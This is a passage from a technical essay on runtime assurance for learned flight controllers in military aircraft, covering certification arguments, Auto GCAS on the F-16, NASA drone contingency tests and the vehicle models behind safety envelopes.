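The idea comes from flight control and at first concerned testing in general. In *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (2013), a report for the Air Force Research Laboratory, Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues credit the original concept to Lockheed Martin and Barron Associates, a small research company in Virginia. They note its similarity to simplex and write that it was a recognized technology by 2002.

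In the report's introduction, Clark argued that certification relied on checking every possible state of a system before fielding it, which is impossible for adaptive software. If engineers could provably bound a system's behavior while it runs, they might rely less on offline checks, "shifting the analysis/test burden to the more provable run time assurance mechanism". This is an early and cautious form of the four-premise argument, since Clark expected only a reduction in offline verification, and only if the bound is provable. Clark added that the boundary depends on assumptions about a known environment and has to allow for every known failure mode. It also has to leave the advanced controller enough room to be useful.

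He drew a comparison with Google's self-driving car, which had by then driven more than 100,000 miles in California with a person on board who could take over. To remove that person, he wrote, engineers would need a certified bounding algorithm that could give absolute guarantees in city traffic. A military aircraft needs the same kind of algorithm whenever nobody on board or on the ground can intervene in time.

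According to Schierman's conference talk *Runtime Assurance for Complex Autonomy*, the Air Force's work with Barron Associates began in 2004. Schierman had led the company's efforts since that year. Under one Air Force contract, the company applied its framework to an automatic landing system. By 2014 the laboratory was funding a three-year effort with Clark as program manager, and a Barron Associates poster summed up the approach in a diagram, in which an uncertified advanced controller combined with a certified monitor and a certified backup makes a "fully certified system".

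The program's main problem was that an uncrewed aircraft has several layers of control. One keeps the aircraft stable, another steers it along a path, a third chooses the path, and a fourth divides the mission among the fleet. Schierman assumed that every layer could contain uncertifiable software, so each would need its own monitor. The team defined these monitors as checkers of assume-guarantee contracts, which state what a component will deliver if certain conditions hold. For example, if all the limits at the stabilizing layer hold and the steering commands are valid, the controller guarantees a stable attitude and accurate tracking of those commands.

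Two entries on the poster bear on later disputes. One contract guarantees that the dynamic model is valid, given the assumed environment and valid inputs, so the scheme already explicitly required engineers to establish the credibility of a vehicle model. For the mission-planning layer, both halves of the contract are marked "TBD", with a question about whether they would depend on the mission. The engineers could write limits for stability and spatial separation but had not yet found a way to write them for mission decisions.

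NASA's Glenn Research Center then worked with the company on a jet engine controller. *Towards Run-time Assurance of Advanced Propulsion Algorithms*, by Wong, Schierman and colleagues, describes a simulated turbofan whose advanced controller regulated estimated thrust, since no sensor measures thrust directly. The monitor reverted to a conventional controller if, for instance, the fan exceeded 4,200 rpm or the compressor's margin against stalling fell below 15 percent. Engine sensors cannot measure that margin either, so on a real engine a model would have to estimate it.

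The monitored values often crossed their limits briefly and came straight back, so keeping the backup engaged for the rest of the mission would have been safe but perhaps too conservative. Wong and colleagues wrote that every component except the advanced controller needs full verification before flight, but that engineers should still verify the advanced controller as far as they can.

Barron engineers also contributed to a NASA contractor report by Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, which compared conventional assurance practice with runtime assurance on one case study. *Runtime Assurance for Autonomous Aerospace Systems*, a journal article by Clark, Richards and colleagues (2020), described the program's framework for uncrewed aircraft.

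### Applying the argument to an airworthiness handbook

The most explicit published version of the argument is a 2023 study by Rowanhill, Hocking, Zutshi and Hobbs, who worked at the safety consultancy Dependable Computing, the software company Galois and the Air Force Research Laboratory. They argue that MIL-HDBK-516C, the handbook of airworthiness criteria that the US military uses to certify aircraft, tacitly assumes a control law simple enough to verify directly against the vehicle, and that neural networks are not simple enough for this.

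They credit Dillsaver, Clark and Zhang (2017) with showing that a switching system could satisfy the handbook's criteria for a simple adaptive controller, and they tried to show the same for a neural network behind a filter. Their motive was practical. According to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023), runtime assurance is the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of neural networks.

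Rowanhill and colleagues write the usual reasoning behind certification as

C_v ∧ V_v ∴_I V_p.

Here, C_v stands for the properties that engineers verify about the controller, V_v for those they verify about the vehicle, and V_p for the properties that make the aircraft safe, such as avoiding collisions and staying inside a geofence. The symbol ∧ means "and". The symbol ∴_I means "therefore" in the inductive sense, where the evidence supports the conclusion without strictly proving it. With runtime assurance the form becomes

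C′_v ∧ R_v ∧ V′_v ∴_I V_p,

where R_v stands for verified properties of the runtime assurance system, and C′_v and V′_v are new sets of controller and vehicle properties that should be easier to verify.

In the first form, a training simulator could serve as evidence for C_v, because testers would use it to show that the network behaves well. In the second form, most of that burden moves to R_v. The controller term shrinks but does not vanish, since the filter still needs, for example, commands that arrive on time. The vehicle term also remains, and that is where a model's credibility matters.

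The researchers went through the criteria in two sections of the handbook, 14 and 15, which deal with system safety and with computer systems and software. Where the handbook's own verification methods were practical for a neural network, they left the criterion alone. Two criteria remained:

- Criterion 14.3.3 requires an evaluation of whether the software contributes to hazardous events. Nobody can verify this over everything a complex network might do. With a filter, engineers can argue that the combined system does not contribute to the particular hazards that the filter's constraints rule out. The researchers state that the argument applies only to those hazards and so satisfies the criterion only partially.
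- Criterion 15.2.3 requires a plan for verifying every function of the system. Here they list no limitation, probably because they had defined the control function's main requirement as satisfying a specified set of safety constraints, which is exactly what the filter does.

The limitation on 14.3.3 is premise 1 in certification terms. If a hazard has no constraint, the argument provides no evidence about it, and the criterion still applies in full. The researchers also kept the network inside the safety case, counting every component of their design except the data recorder as a safety supporting element.

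The assurance argument for the two criteria is a tree in which each claim rests on evidence or on smaller claims. The top claim is that the network and filter together keep the aircraft safe even when the network outputs an unsafe command. A command is safe if carrying it out correctly keeps the vehicle within the constraints, now and for as long as the system stays in uninterrupted control. Because this definition assumes correct execution, the claim does not cover a jammed control surface.

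Tests of representative scenarios support the top claim but do not establish it. The rest of the support comes from the filter's safety theorem, so engineers have to show that they built the barrier functions correctly and that a single command can satisfy all of them at once.

The evidence for the barrier functions brings simulation back in. These are some of the claims and the evidence required for each:

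| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The models of how the vehicle and other objects move are sufficient | Model analysis and review; higher-fidelity simulation; checks that the simulation is valid |
| The models of outside disturbances are sufficient | Table of limits on the parameters; review of standards and literature; expert review |
| The control states, rates and delays are known | Documentation |
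| The gap between commanded and actual motion is acceptable | Simulation results; simulation validity |
| The filter works in abnormal conditions | Model analysis; expert review of the conditions; plots of the vehicle's response |

The barrier functions use a fairly simple vehicle model, which engineers compare with a more detailed simulation. That simulation also needs validation, and the obvious source is flight data. It must be credible for checking that the simple model is good enough near the constraints, which is a much narrower use than training and needs its own validation. The table doesn't cover the simulator in which the network learned, unless a program uses the same simulator for both jobs.

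Rowanhill and colleagues counted 51 pieces of evidence, although the categories in their tally add up to 55. The largest category is proofs, equations and mathematical analysis, with 11 items. Simulation inputs account for 8 and simulation results for 5, so about a quarter of the list deals directly with simulation. This suggests that runtime assurance replaces one demand for credibility with a smaller, better-defined one. The researchers did not claim that it removes the need for credible simulation.

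The study shows that engineers can write such an argument, but not that a certifying authority would accept it. The aircraft was abstract, and nobody collected the 51 pieces of evidence. The researchers did not have time to analyze other important parts of the handbook, including sections 4 and 6 on systems and control behavior, which would surely matter for a flight controller. They considered the handbook's standard methods applicable to failures and faults, and left out their argument about these for lack of space. The published version therefore does little to support premise 4. The researchers add that domain and regulatory experts must always check the quality of such arguments.

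### A restatement from 2026

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, ask exactly when a safety guarantee stops depending on the controller. Their primary controller can be almost anything, including an adversary that knows the true state and the monitor's decisions and picks the worst command it can. They prove that

P(a limit is broken) ≤ Γ + Σ ε_t + η

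for every such controller, even if someone replaces it in mid-flight.

Γ is the probability that at some point in the mission the true state lies outside the set of states the monitor considers possible. ε_t is the probability that the monitor approves a command at step t that would be unsafe in one of those states, and the bound sums these probabilities over the mission. η is the probability that the design-time safety case fails, for example because the backup cannot do what its designers proved it could do. The controller affects how often the backup has to step in and whether the mission succeeds, but it does not affect any term in the bound.

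A monitor that checks ten commands a second makes 36,000 checks in an hour, so a one-in-a-million error in each check adds up to 3.6 percent. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a deterministic check, which makes every ε_t zero and leaves Γ + η.

The theorem has conditions that a careless design could break. The controller must have no route to the actuators except through the monitor. This excludes a monitor that skips its check whenever the controller reports high confidence, because a bad controller could always report high confidence. The monitor must also certify a whole set of commands at once. Suppose it tests each proposal separately and approves an unsafe one 5 percent of the time. A planner that keeps proposing unsafe alternatives until one passes will succeed 40 percent of the time with ten independent tries and 92 percent with fifty.

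The estimate of sensor error that Γ relies on must also hold for every controller. Calibrating it on flights by one controller does not show that it holds for another, which may fly the aircraft into conditions where the sensors are less accurate. If engineers calibrate it in the training simulator, the safety claim still depends on that simulator.

The limits in the theorem correspond to premise 1, while Γ and the ban on bypassing the monitor cover much of premise 3. The theorem helps least with premise 2, because Wan and colleagues deliberately take no position on how engineers work out which commands are safe. They suggest adding error estimates for the models used in the design-time safety case as a natural next step. Until someone does that for a particular aircraft, an optimistic vehicle model makes the bound equally wrong for every controller.

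Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, reach a similar position without a theorem. They separate a learned controller's capability from its authority. The controller proposes actions, but it has authority to act only while a monitor finds that the safety conditions hold. Its correctness is then no longer a prerequisite for "every system-level safety claim", though some claims may still depend on it. They also expect testing to set many of the monitor's thresholds, since formal analysis often cannot supply them, and they state that thresholds found this way are not formal guarantees. Some of that testing will be done in simulation near the boundary of the envelope, where the simulator's errors would carry over directly into the monitor's thresholds.

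## Which hazards a safety envelope can express

Engineers can usually write physical dangers as limits on measurable states, as the first premise requires, but they mostly can't do this for errors of judgment.

### Physical limits and errors of judgment

A safety envelope can express a hazard if the aircraft can measure a quantity that tracks the hazard, engineers know which values of that quantity are safe, and a backup action keeps the quantity within those values. The table applies these conditions to common hazards of a combat aircraft.

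| Hazard | What the monitor can check | Backup action |
|---|---|---|
| Hitting the ground | Height above stored terrain | Roll upright and pull up |
| Leaving the permitted area | Distance to the boundary | Turn back or land |
| Colliding with another aircraft | Predicted separation | Turn or climb away |
| Overstressing the airframe | Load factor | Reduce the commanded pull |
| Stalling | Airspeed and wing angle to the airflow | Lower the nose |
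| Engaging the wrong target | Nothing simple | Withhold the weapon |
| Misreading a teammate | Nothing simple | None that always works |
| Choosing a tactic that fails | Nothing without a model of the opponent | Leave the fight, if possible |

Wrong targets, misread teammates and failed tactics are errors of judgment, and each is hard to express as a limit for a different reason.

Target identity is difficult to express in a safety envelope. Suppose two trucks of the same make drive down the same road at the same speed, one carrying missiles and the other grain. If their position, speed and range are the same, any envelope function h(x) built from those variables has the same value for both, so the envelope must either permit both attacks or forbid both. Withholding the weapon would be an excellent backup action, but the monitor has no simple test for when to use it.

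Engineers could add the target's identity to the state, but the monitor would then need a classifier to estimate it, probably another neural network. Suppose the classifier labels 95 percent of vehicles correctly, and an area contains 20 military and 980 civilian vehicles. If the controller proposes attacking all 1,000, the classifier approves attacks on 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones, so 72 percent of the approved attacks are wrong. If a better controller proposes attacking the 20 military vehicles and only 10 civilian ones, and its errors are independent of the classifier's, the classifier approves attacks on 19 military vehicles and an average of 0.5 civilian ones. The share of approved attacks that are wrong therefore depends heavily on how good the controller is, and runtime assurance was supposed to remove that dependence.

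Hazards involving teammates are difficult to express because they can depend on intent. If the crewed lead aircraft in a formation suddenly descends, the pilot may be starting an attack that the uncrewed wingman should join, or leaving the fight with a damaged engine while the wingman should stay and cover the retreat. At first the lead's motion is the same in both cases, and either response can stay within every altitude and separation limit. The monitor can keep the wingman from hitting the lead, but it cannot tell which response is right.

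A failed tactic comes closest to having a recoverable set. In principle, engineers could compute the states from which the aircraft can escape whatever the opponent does. Suppose an enemy missile averages 900 m/s for 30 seconds and the aircraft flees at 300 m/s. The missile covers 27 km and the aircraft 9 km, so the aircraft must start at least 18 km away, ignoring the time to turn. If the missile actually averages 1,000 m/s for 36 seconds, the distance is about 25 km. The edge of the set therefore depends on intelligence about a weapon whose performance the enemy keeps secret. The set may also be useless in a fight, because an aircraft that stays inside it may never get close enough to use its own weapons.

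### How Auto GCAS predicts and recovers

Auto GCAS, the F-16 system that intervenes when the predicted path of its own pull-up meets the terrain, is the best evidence for the first premise, because it guards against one physical hazard with one maneuver. Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a briefing by NASA's manager of the test project, set out how it works. The system scans the stored terrain along the aircraft's path and keeps the highest point in each band of distance, which reduces the landscape to a profile of height against range. It then predicts its own recovery in three phases:

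1. In the delay phase, the aircraft continues its present motion until the autopilot takes effect.
2. In the maneuver phase, the aircraft rolls to wings level and pulls 5 g.
3. In the final phase, the aircraft climbs in a straight line.

The prediction takes account of the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust.

Auto GCAS decides only when to pull up. In *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, Suplisson (2015) explains that one maneuver is enough for a fighter because it can climb over obstacles with relative ease. The system allows for a pull as weak as 2 g when the aircraft is slow. A tanker or transport may have to turn to avoid a mountain it can't climb over, so its monitor would have to compare several recoveries. NASA showed in 2013 that this was feasible with a small drone that chose the best of three escape maneuvers.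 A smartphone aboard the drone ran the algorithm and stored a terrain map of the United States.

### Why preventing the crash comes last

The designers ranked the system's requirements, and preventing collisions comes third. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* gives the order:

1. Do no harm. The system must not cause a loss of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
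2. Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, use air-to-ground weapons, maneuver in air combat and fly in close formation.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Suplisson puts the requirements in this order because the system can't meet the third without meeting the other two. Pilots may turn the system off if it interrupts their missions. To avoid doing harm, the system checks the integrity of its own data and intervenes only when it is highly certain that the maneuver will not make matters worse.

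This order suits an aircraft with a competent pilot, who will nearly always avoid the ground if the system does nothing when its data are doubtful. If the primary controller is an unverified neural network, doing nothing leaves the aircraft without protection. A monitor for a learned controller should probably hand control to the backup when data are doubtful, provided the backup can fly without them. This would cause more nuisance interventions, so the F-16's record gives limited guidance on how often such a monitor would interrupt a learned controller.

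### Measuring nuisance interventions

Suplisson attributes the 1.5-second nuisance criterion to flight tests in 1997. A 1995 study had examined pilots' own pull-ups, but in the 1997 tests the test pilots triggered an automatic recovery so that every pull-up was the same. They repeated each dive at progressively lower altitudes and rated their anxiety after each one. The 1.5-second boundary came from those ratings.

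Skoog argues in a briefing that time is a better measure than distance because it accounts for dive angle, speed and aircraft performance. For example, a margin of 150 m is 1.5 seconds for an aircraft descending at 100 m/s but only 0.6 seconds at 240 m/s.

For the tests that began in 2009, the team planned to simulate every run before flying it with at least four seconds of reaction time. They would then reduce the margin to three seconds, two and finally 1.5, stopping earlier if the crew reached its comfort limit. The plan covered dives of up to 90 degrees, inverted flight and speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, with separate flights to look for nuisance interventions. According to Airman Magazine, testing ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

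The 1.5-second figure applies only to the F-16. Suplisson notes that the boundary for heavy military aircraft is unknown and would need its own flight tests. Altunkaya and Ozkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design*, conclude that researchers have paid too little attention to nuisance interventions. For a learned controller, engineers would also need a new measure, because a neural network cannot rate its anxiety. The obvious substitute is how much of the mission is lost to each intervention, which has to be measured in a mission simulation or a live trial.

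### What Auto GCAS has saved, and what it has not

Lockheed Martin, which developed Auto GCAS with the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) and NASA, says on its product page, *Auto GCAS*, that the system has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The head of its Israeli subsidiary said it had saved at least that many when she announced that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, according to the news service JNS in *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. AFRL's page, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. The US Navy plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

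These counts involve judgment. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that Auto GCAS had saved two pilots who passed out over Nevada, although both woke up during the pull-up and helped with the recovery. EurAsian Times reports that the Safety Center counted three incidents as saves while Lockheed Martin accepted only one, apparently because the available data and software versions differed.

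The total of twelve aircraft saved since late 2014, about one a year, seems plausible. Suplisson lists 17 F-16s lost between 2000 and 2013 in crashes that the system could have prevented, or about 1.2 a year. The comparison is rough because fleet size and flying hours have changed.

The project team defined a preventable crash as one in which a fully functioning aircraft with its landing gear up hits the ground because the pilot is disoriented, distracted or incapacitated. This definition leaves out several kinds of accident that have occurred since the system entered service:

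- In June 2016, two F-16s collided head-on over Georgia, and both pilots ejected, according to the U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Accident Investigation Board Report*. Auto GCAS does not guard against other aircraft.
- In May 2023, an F-16 in South Korea partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after takeoff. Its inertial navigation and Auto GCAS were among the systems that failed within the next 30 seconds, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.
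- In December 2023, another F-16 crashed in South Korea after its combined satellite and inertial navigation unit failed in bad weather, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force releases findings on 2023 Kunsan Air Base F-16C mishap*. Auto GCAS also depends on precise navigation data.

The first premise failed only in the Georgia collision, because the envelope did not include the hazard. In both South Korean crashes, the envelope included the ground, but the aircraft lost equipment that a monitor needs.

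Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 while its fleet was still waiting for Auto GCAS, an automatic ground collision avoidance system that was hard to fit to aircraft with analog flight controls. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS uses data from the mission computer and would not have worked if that computer had failed.

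### When two envelopes conflict

Adding an envelope for other aircraft would cover collisions like the one over Georgia, but two envelopes can require incompatible recoveries. In the earlier floor example, an aircraft descending at 100 m/s needs 217 m to recover. Suppose it is 300 m above the floor, and another aircraft, flying level 100 m above the floor, will pass directly underneath in 3.8 seconds. The two must stay at least 150 m apart.

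The ground monitor finds a safe maneuver because an immediate pull-up bottoms out 83 m above the floor, but that maneuver would bring the aircraft within 17 m of the other one's altitude as they pass. The separation monitor also finds a safe maneuver because continuing the dive would put the aircraft 180 m below the other one by then, but this would also put it 80 m below the floor. The state is in both recoverable sets, yet no vertical maneuver satisfies both limits. A combined monitor would have had to start the pull-up at 467 m to end 150 m above the other aircraft.

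A joint calculation can find that earlier trigger if the monitor can predict where the other aircraft will be. Lockheed Martin and the US government have developed a system for fighters, the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, that guards against both ground and midair collisions.

### NASA's tests of choosing between contingencies

A simpler way to resolve conflicts is to rank the possible responses in advance. NASA tested this with an eight-rotor drone whose monitors operated independently of its commercial autopilot. In *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, Ancel, Young and colleagues describe how the operator sets the order before the flight. Landing immediately came first, flying to an assigned landing site second, and hovering third. If several hazards occurred at once, the software chose the highest-ranked response that any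 of them called for.

The prescribed response was to land immediately if the drone lost navigation or ran low on battery, to go to the assigned site if it lost the pilot's radio link, and to hover if it came within 50 feet of a building. For loss of control, the software combined the likelihood of a crash with the probability that the falling drone would injure someone and looked up the response in a table.

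Ancel, Moore and colleagues report two series of flights in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*. In 61 flights between August 2021 and July 2022, the software only logged the responses it would have chosen. In 54 flights from then until October 2023, it sent commands to the autopilot. The test range had no tall buildings or crowds, so the team added virtual ones. They also set a constant simulated wind of 8 m/s, which made the software treat loss of control as at least probable.

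On one flight the drone twice came too close to a virtual building and hovered both times. Later it approached a dense virtual crowd while also close to a building, and the software sent it to the assigned landing site, overriding the lower-ranked instruction to hover. Finally, when the drone was in a narrow corridor between two buildings and above a dense crowd, the software commanded an immediate landing instead of a hover. The pilot took back control within seconds each time.

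The software followed its ranking correctly, but the top-ranked action may not always be the safest. Before the drone left for the landing site, a separate check confirmed that its navigation worked and that the site's coordinates were valid, but the listed conditions did not include a clear route past the building. In the corridor, the top-ranked response began a descent towards the virtual crowd. A controlled landing is better than a fall, but flying a few seconds further might have been better still. The tests did not cover how the autopilot performed after a change of mode, so they can't show whether it would have been.

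Ancel and colleagues acknowledge that the virtual hazards allowed good verification but not full validation. The software also wasn't the only system that could redirect the drone. On another flight, the autopilot's failsafe responded to a weak telemetry signal by sending the drone towards a landing site as it neared a virtual building. NASA's next step was to coordinate the contingency software with systems that detect and avoid other aircraft.

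### Missions without a safe fallback

The drone could usually hover or land, but some military missions include periods when no backup action is safe.

In close formation, the recoverable set depends on how the other pilot flies. Suppose a wingman flies 10 m from its lead. If the lead accelerates towards it at 50 m/s², or about 5 g, the gap closes in 0.63 seconds. A backup that takes half a second to act then has about 0.13 seconds to move the aircraft. If the lead never accelerates towards the wingman at more than 5 m/s², the gap takes at least two seconds to close, and the backup may be able to avoid a collision. Engineers can therefore define an envelope for close formation only by assuming that the lead flies gently, which a lead pilot under attack is unlikely to do.

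During a defensive maneuver, reducing one danger can increase another. Suppose an aircraft is turning hard near the ground to avoid a missile, and its monitor has a large buffer. At the moment the monitor would intervene, continuing the turn carries a 10 percent chance of hitting the ground and, if the aircraft misses the ground, a 20 percent chance of being hit by the missile, so the total chance of losing the aircraft is 28 percent. If the monitor levels the wings and climbs, it removes the risk of hitting the ground, but the steadier path raises the missile's chance of hitting to 40 percent. The intervention keeps the aircraft within the monitor's safety limit but makes its loss more likely. To set the buffer correctly, engineers need an estimate of the missile's effectiveness, which the ground envelope does not contain.

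A weapon in the last seconds of flight cannot loiter or return. It may still steer towards empty ground, but only for a short time. With a sideways acceleration of 50 m/s², it can move 625 m off its path in five seconds but only 100 m in two. If the nearest empty ground is 300 m away, the weapon must turn at least 3.5 seconds before impact. After that, no backup manoeuvre can reach the empty ground. Destroying the weapon in flight may help, but whether that is safe depends on what is below.

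### What the simulator still has to show

Even a perfect ground envelope leaves many aircraft losses uncovered. Lockheed Martin cites Air Force statistics in which flying into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths but only 26 percent of aircraft losses. The second figure is the relevant one for an uncrewed aircraft. If a learned controller lost aircraft in the same proportions, a perfect ground monitor would allow the controller's loss rate to be 1.35 times higher for the same overall target. The 300,000 failure-free hours in the earlier example would fall to about 222,000, whereas a monitor that covered nine in ten losses would reduce them to 30,000.

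The comparison is probably too harsh, because some of the other losses must come from mechanical failures that no controller causes. A neural network can't lose consciousness in a hard turn, so its accidents will not follow the same pattern as those of human pilots. But a program can't claim the larger reduction without evidence about which accidents its controller would cause, and much of that evidence has to come from simulation.

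The simulator therefore still has to provide evidence about every hazard outside the envelope. Rowanhill and colleagues accepted this limit in their handbook study. The simulator must reproduce what the sensors would show, including civilian vehicles and decoys, to test target selection. It also needs realistic human pilots to test teamwork and realistic opponents to test tactics.

Any simulation used to show that the controller can do its job must include the monitor. A controller that wins simulated fights by diving to within a second of hitting the ground may lose them once the monitor interrupts the dives.

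### Narrowing the mission or keeping a human decision

Advocates can reply that programs don't have to leave these hazards to the controller, because they can narrow the aircraft's mission or leave the difficult decisions to a person.

Narrowing the mission works well when it removes the hazard altogether. For example, an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft cannot attack the wrong truck. A narrower mission can also turn a question about what a vehicle is into one about where it is. Suppose commanders allow attacks only inside an area with 20 military and five civilian vehicles. Even if the controller proposes to attack all 25, the earlier 95 percent classifier approves an average of 19 military vehicles and 0.25 civilian vehicles. The monitor can enforce the boundary, but someone still has to justify the claim about which vehicles are inside it, and that requires recent and accurate intelligence.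 This claim may be easier to check than the controller's judgment.

Operating limits reduce what the aircraft can do. A wingman that must stay 1,000 m from its lead no longer needs an envelope for close formation, but it can't fly in close formation either. If a program applies enough such limits to remove every error of judgment, there may be little reason left to use a learned controller.

Keeping a human decision can leave the mission intact. D'Urso (2026) reported in July, in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, that DARPA and the US Air Force are flying F-16s modified for AI control with a human on the loop. "On the loop" usually means that a person supervises the system and can step in, but doesn't approve each action beforehand.

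Supervision helps only if the supervisor has enough time and independent information. Auto GCAS exists because pilots often lacked the time. Suplisson cites a Department of Defense finding that warnings, training and other measures had produced no statistically significant change in the rate of fighter crashes into the ground over 40 years. During the 2016 rescue over Arizona, the student's instructor, watching from another jet, could only radio repeated calls to recover. According to Airman Magazine, the student was less than four seconds from impact.

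Information is the weaker point in targeting. Suppose a supervisor catches 90 percent of wrong targets when examining the evidence independently, but accepts the label on the screen 60 percent of the time. The supervisor then catches only 36 percent of wrong targets. To learn the real figures, a program has to test the person and the machine together, usually in a simulator that credibly reproduces what the person would see.

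A human decision is therefore most useful for weapon release, because the aircraft can usually hold the weapon safely while it waits for an answer. It offers much less protection in close formation or a dogfight, where danger can develop faster than a supervisor can respond. In those cases, a program has to restrict the mission or produce evidence that the controller's own decisions are good enough.

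## The vehicle model behind the envelope

When an envelope can express a hazard, the safety argument also depends on its second premise, that the real vehicle never does worse than the model used to compute the envelope's recoverable set. The safety theorem assumes this, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

### A correct proof about the wrong aircraft

In the floor example, the monitor assumes a net pull-up of 30 m/s² after a half-second delay, so in a 100 m/s dive it intervenes 217 m above the floor. If the real aircraft manages only 24 m/s², the recovery takes 50 + 100²/(2 × 24) = 258 m. The aircraft crosses the floor still descending at 45 m/s and levels off 42 m below it. The proof is still valid, but it only covers an aircraft that can pull up at 30 m/s².

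The shortfall is v²/240, so it grows with the square of the descent rate, from 10 m at 50 m/s to 167 m at 200 m/s. A fixed 50 m buffer would cover the error in dives slower than about 110 m/s but not in faster ones, so tests flown only in gentle dives would not reveal it.

Ordinary causes can produce errors of this size. The invented fighter that stalls at 125 knots in level flight can lift four times its weight at 250 knots, which gives a net upward acceleration of 29 m/s² when the lift points straight up. At 230 knots it can lift only 3.4 times its weight, and the net acceleration falls to 23 m/s², so a model that ignores a loss of 20 knots during the maneuver is wrong by a fifth.

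### How each method uses the model

Engineers who compute the set before flight often use backward reachability. They start from the states that break a limit and work backwards to find every state from which the backup can no longer avoid them. The remaining states form the recoverable set. One version solves a Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid of states. With 50 grid points per variable, the two-variable floor example needs 2,500 points, and an aircraft model with eight variables needs 39 trillion. The model must be accurate across the whole grid, because an error in one region can move the edge of the set in another.

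In a popular shortcut that avoids this work, the monitor predicts where the primary controller will take the vehicle and switches to the backup when the predicted path enters the forbidden region. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) gives counterexamples in which the backup takes over too late. Switching at the edge of the recoverable set prevents these late takeovers, though it sometimes interrupts the primary controller when it could have continued.

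Engineers use the model to choose the barrier function h, and the flight computer uses it at every step to calculate how fast h will change. In the floor example, h = z − v²/60, where z is the height above the floor and 60 is twice the assumed pull-up. The filter's rule, u ≥ 30(1 − h/v), contains the same assumption. For more complicated vehicles, engineers often build h from a Lyapunov function, a quantity resembling energy that never rises while the backup is flying. A vehicle that starts below a given level of this quantity stays below it, but only if the model is right that the quantity never rises.

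Prediction at run time demands the least of the model, but errors accumulate along the predicted path. Black-Box Simplex depends on its model in the same way, and Mehmood and colleagues note that conventional control theory also assumes an accurate model.

Miller and colleagues propose a monitor that needs no analytical model and instead learns when to switch controllers by reinforcement learning. The reward is designed so that a policy with a non-negative score is safe. In most of their simulated aircraft scenarios, the monitor left the primary controller in charge for longer than existing methods did. But a monitor trained this way is shown to be safe only in the simulator it learned from. This would weaken the argument about simulators, because the monitor would need a credible training simulator of its own.

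### A bound in place of an accurate model

Hobbs and colleagues, in their survey, describe two responses to the fact that real vehicles never follow their models exactly. Engineers can build a more detailed model, which is laborious and sometimes fruitless, because the complicated model can turn out less accurate than the simple one it replaced. Or they can keep the simple model and add a term for everything it gets wrong:

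ẋ = f(x) + g₁(x)u + g₂(x)w.

Here w is a disturbance assumed to stay within a bounded set W. If a barrier condition holds for every w in W, the vehicle stays safe without anyone having to predict w. When W is a box or another shape with flat sides, it is enough to check the condition at the corners.

Suppose the aircraft in the floor example can deliver up to 6 m/s² more or less than the filter commands. The strongest command, 30 m/s², is then sure to produce at least 24, so the envelope becomes h = z − v²/48. Taking the worst case, w = −6, and α(h) = h as before, the barrier condition is

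u ≥ 30 − 24h/v.

At the edge of the envelope, where h is zero, the filter commands 30 m/s², which the actuators can still supply. In a steady dive at 100 m/s, again leaving out the delay, this filter begins to resist at 333 m, whereas the original began at 267 m. The bound accounts for the extra 67 m, which an aircraft that really pulls 30 m/s² loses on every dive with no benefit.

A monitor that predicts at run time can use the same idea by predicting all the paths the disturbance allows instead of a single path. If the pull-up acceleration can be anything from 24 to 36 m/s², the aircraft levels off between 189 and 258 m below the point of intervention, and the monitor has to act on the larger figure. Computing the set of possible paths exactly is hard, but Hobbs and colleagues describe a method that encloses it in a box by running one simulation with twice as many variables.

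A simulator built on the pessimistic figure would train the controller on an aircraft more sluggish than the real one, so the controller would avoid maneuvers that it could have flown.

### Why engineers can justify a bound more easily

A bounding model usually contains few quantities. Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, proved the safety of several drone operations with a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft systems.) The primary controller in these proofs is a black box. In one of them, a drone meets another head-on and the backup sidesteps. The monitor lets the primary controller continue while the gap exceeds

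D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A)),

where D is the required separation, V the maximum speed of either drone, A the sideways acceleration, and τ the longest time between checks. The square root is the time it takes to move sideways by D. With D = 50 m, V = 20 m/s, A = 4 m/s² and τ = 0.5 seconds, the monitor has to act at 270 m. If the drone can manage only 3.2 m/s² sideways, it needs 294 m. Engineers can measure every quantity in the formula that belongs to their own drone, and they know in which direction an error is dangerous.

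Testers can also check the bound by flying the backup maneuver, which is the same every time. If 59 pull-ups in a row, flown in representative conditions, all reach at least 24 m/s², testers can be 95 percent confident that at least 95 percent of such pull-ups will. Raising that share to 99 percent at the same confidence takes 299 successful pull-ups in a row. The 1,670 recoveries without a failure in the Auto GCAS tests would support a share of about 99.8 percent, if they were a fair sample.

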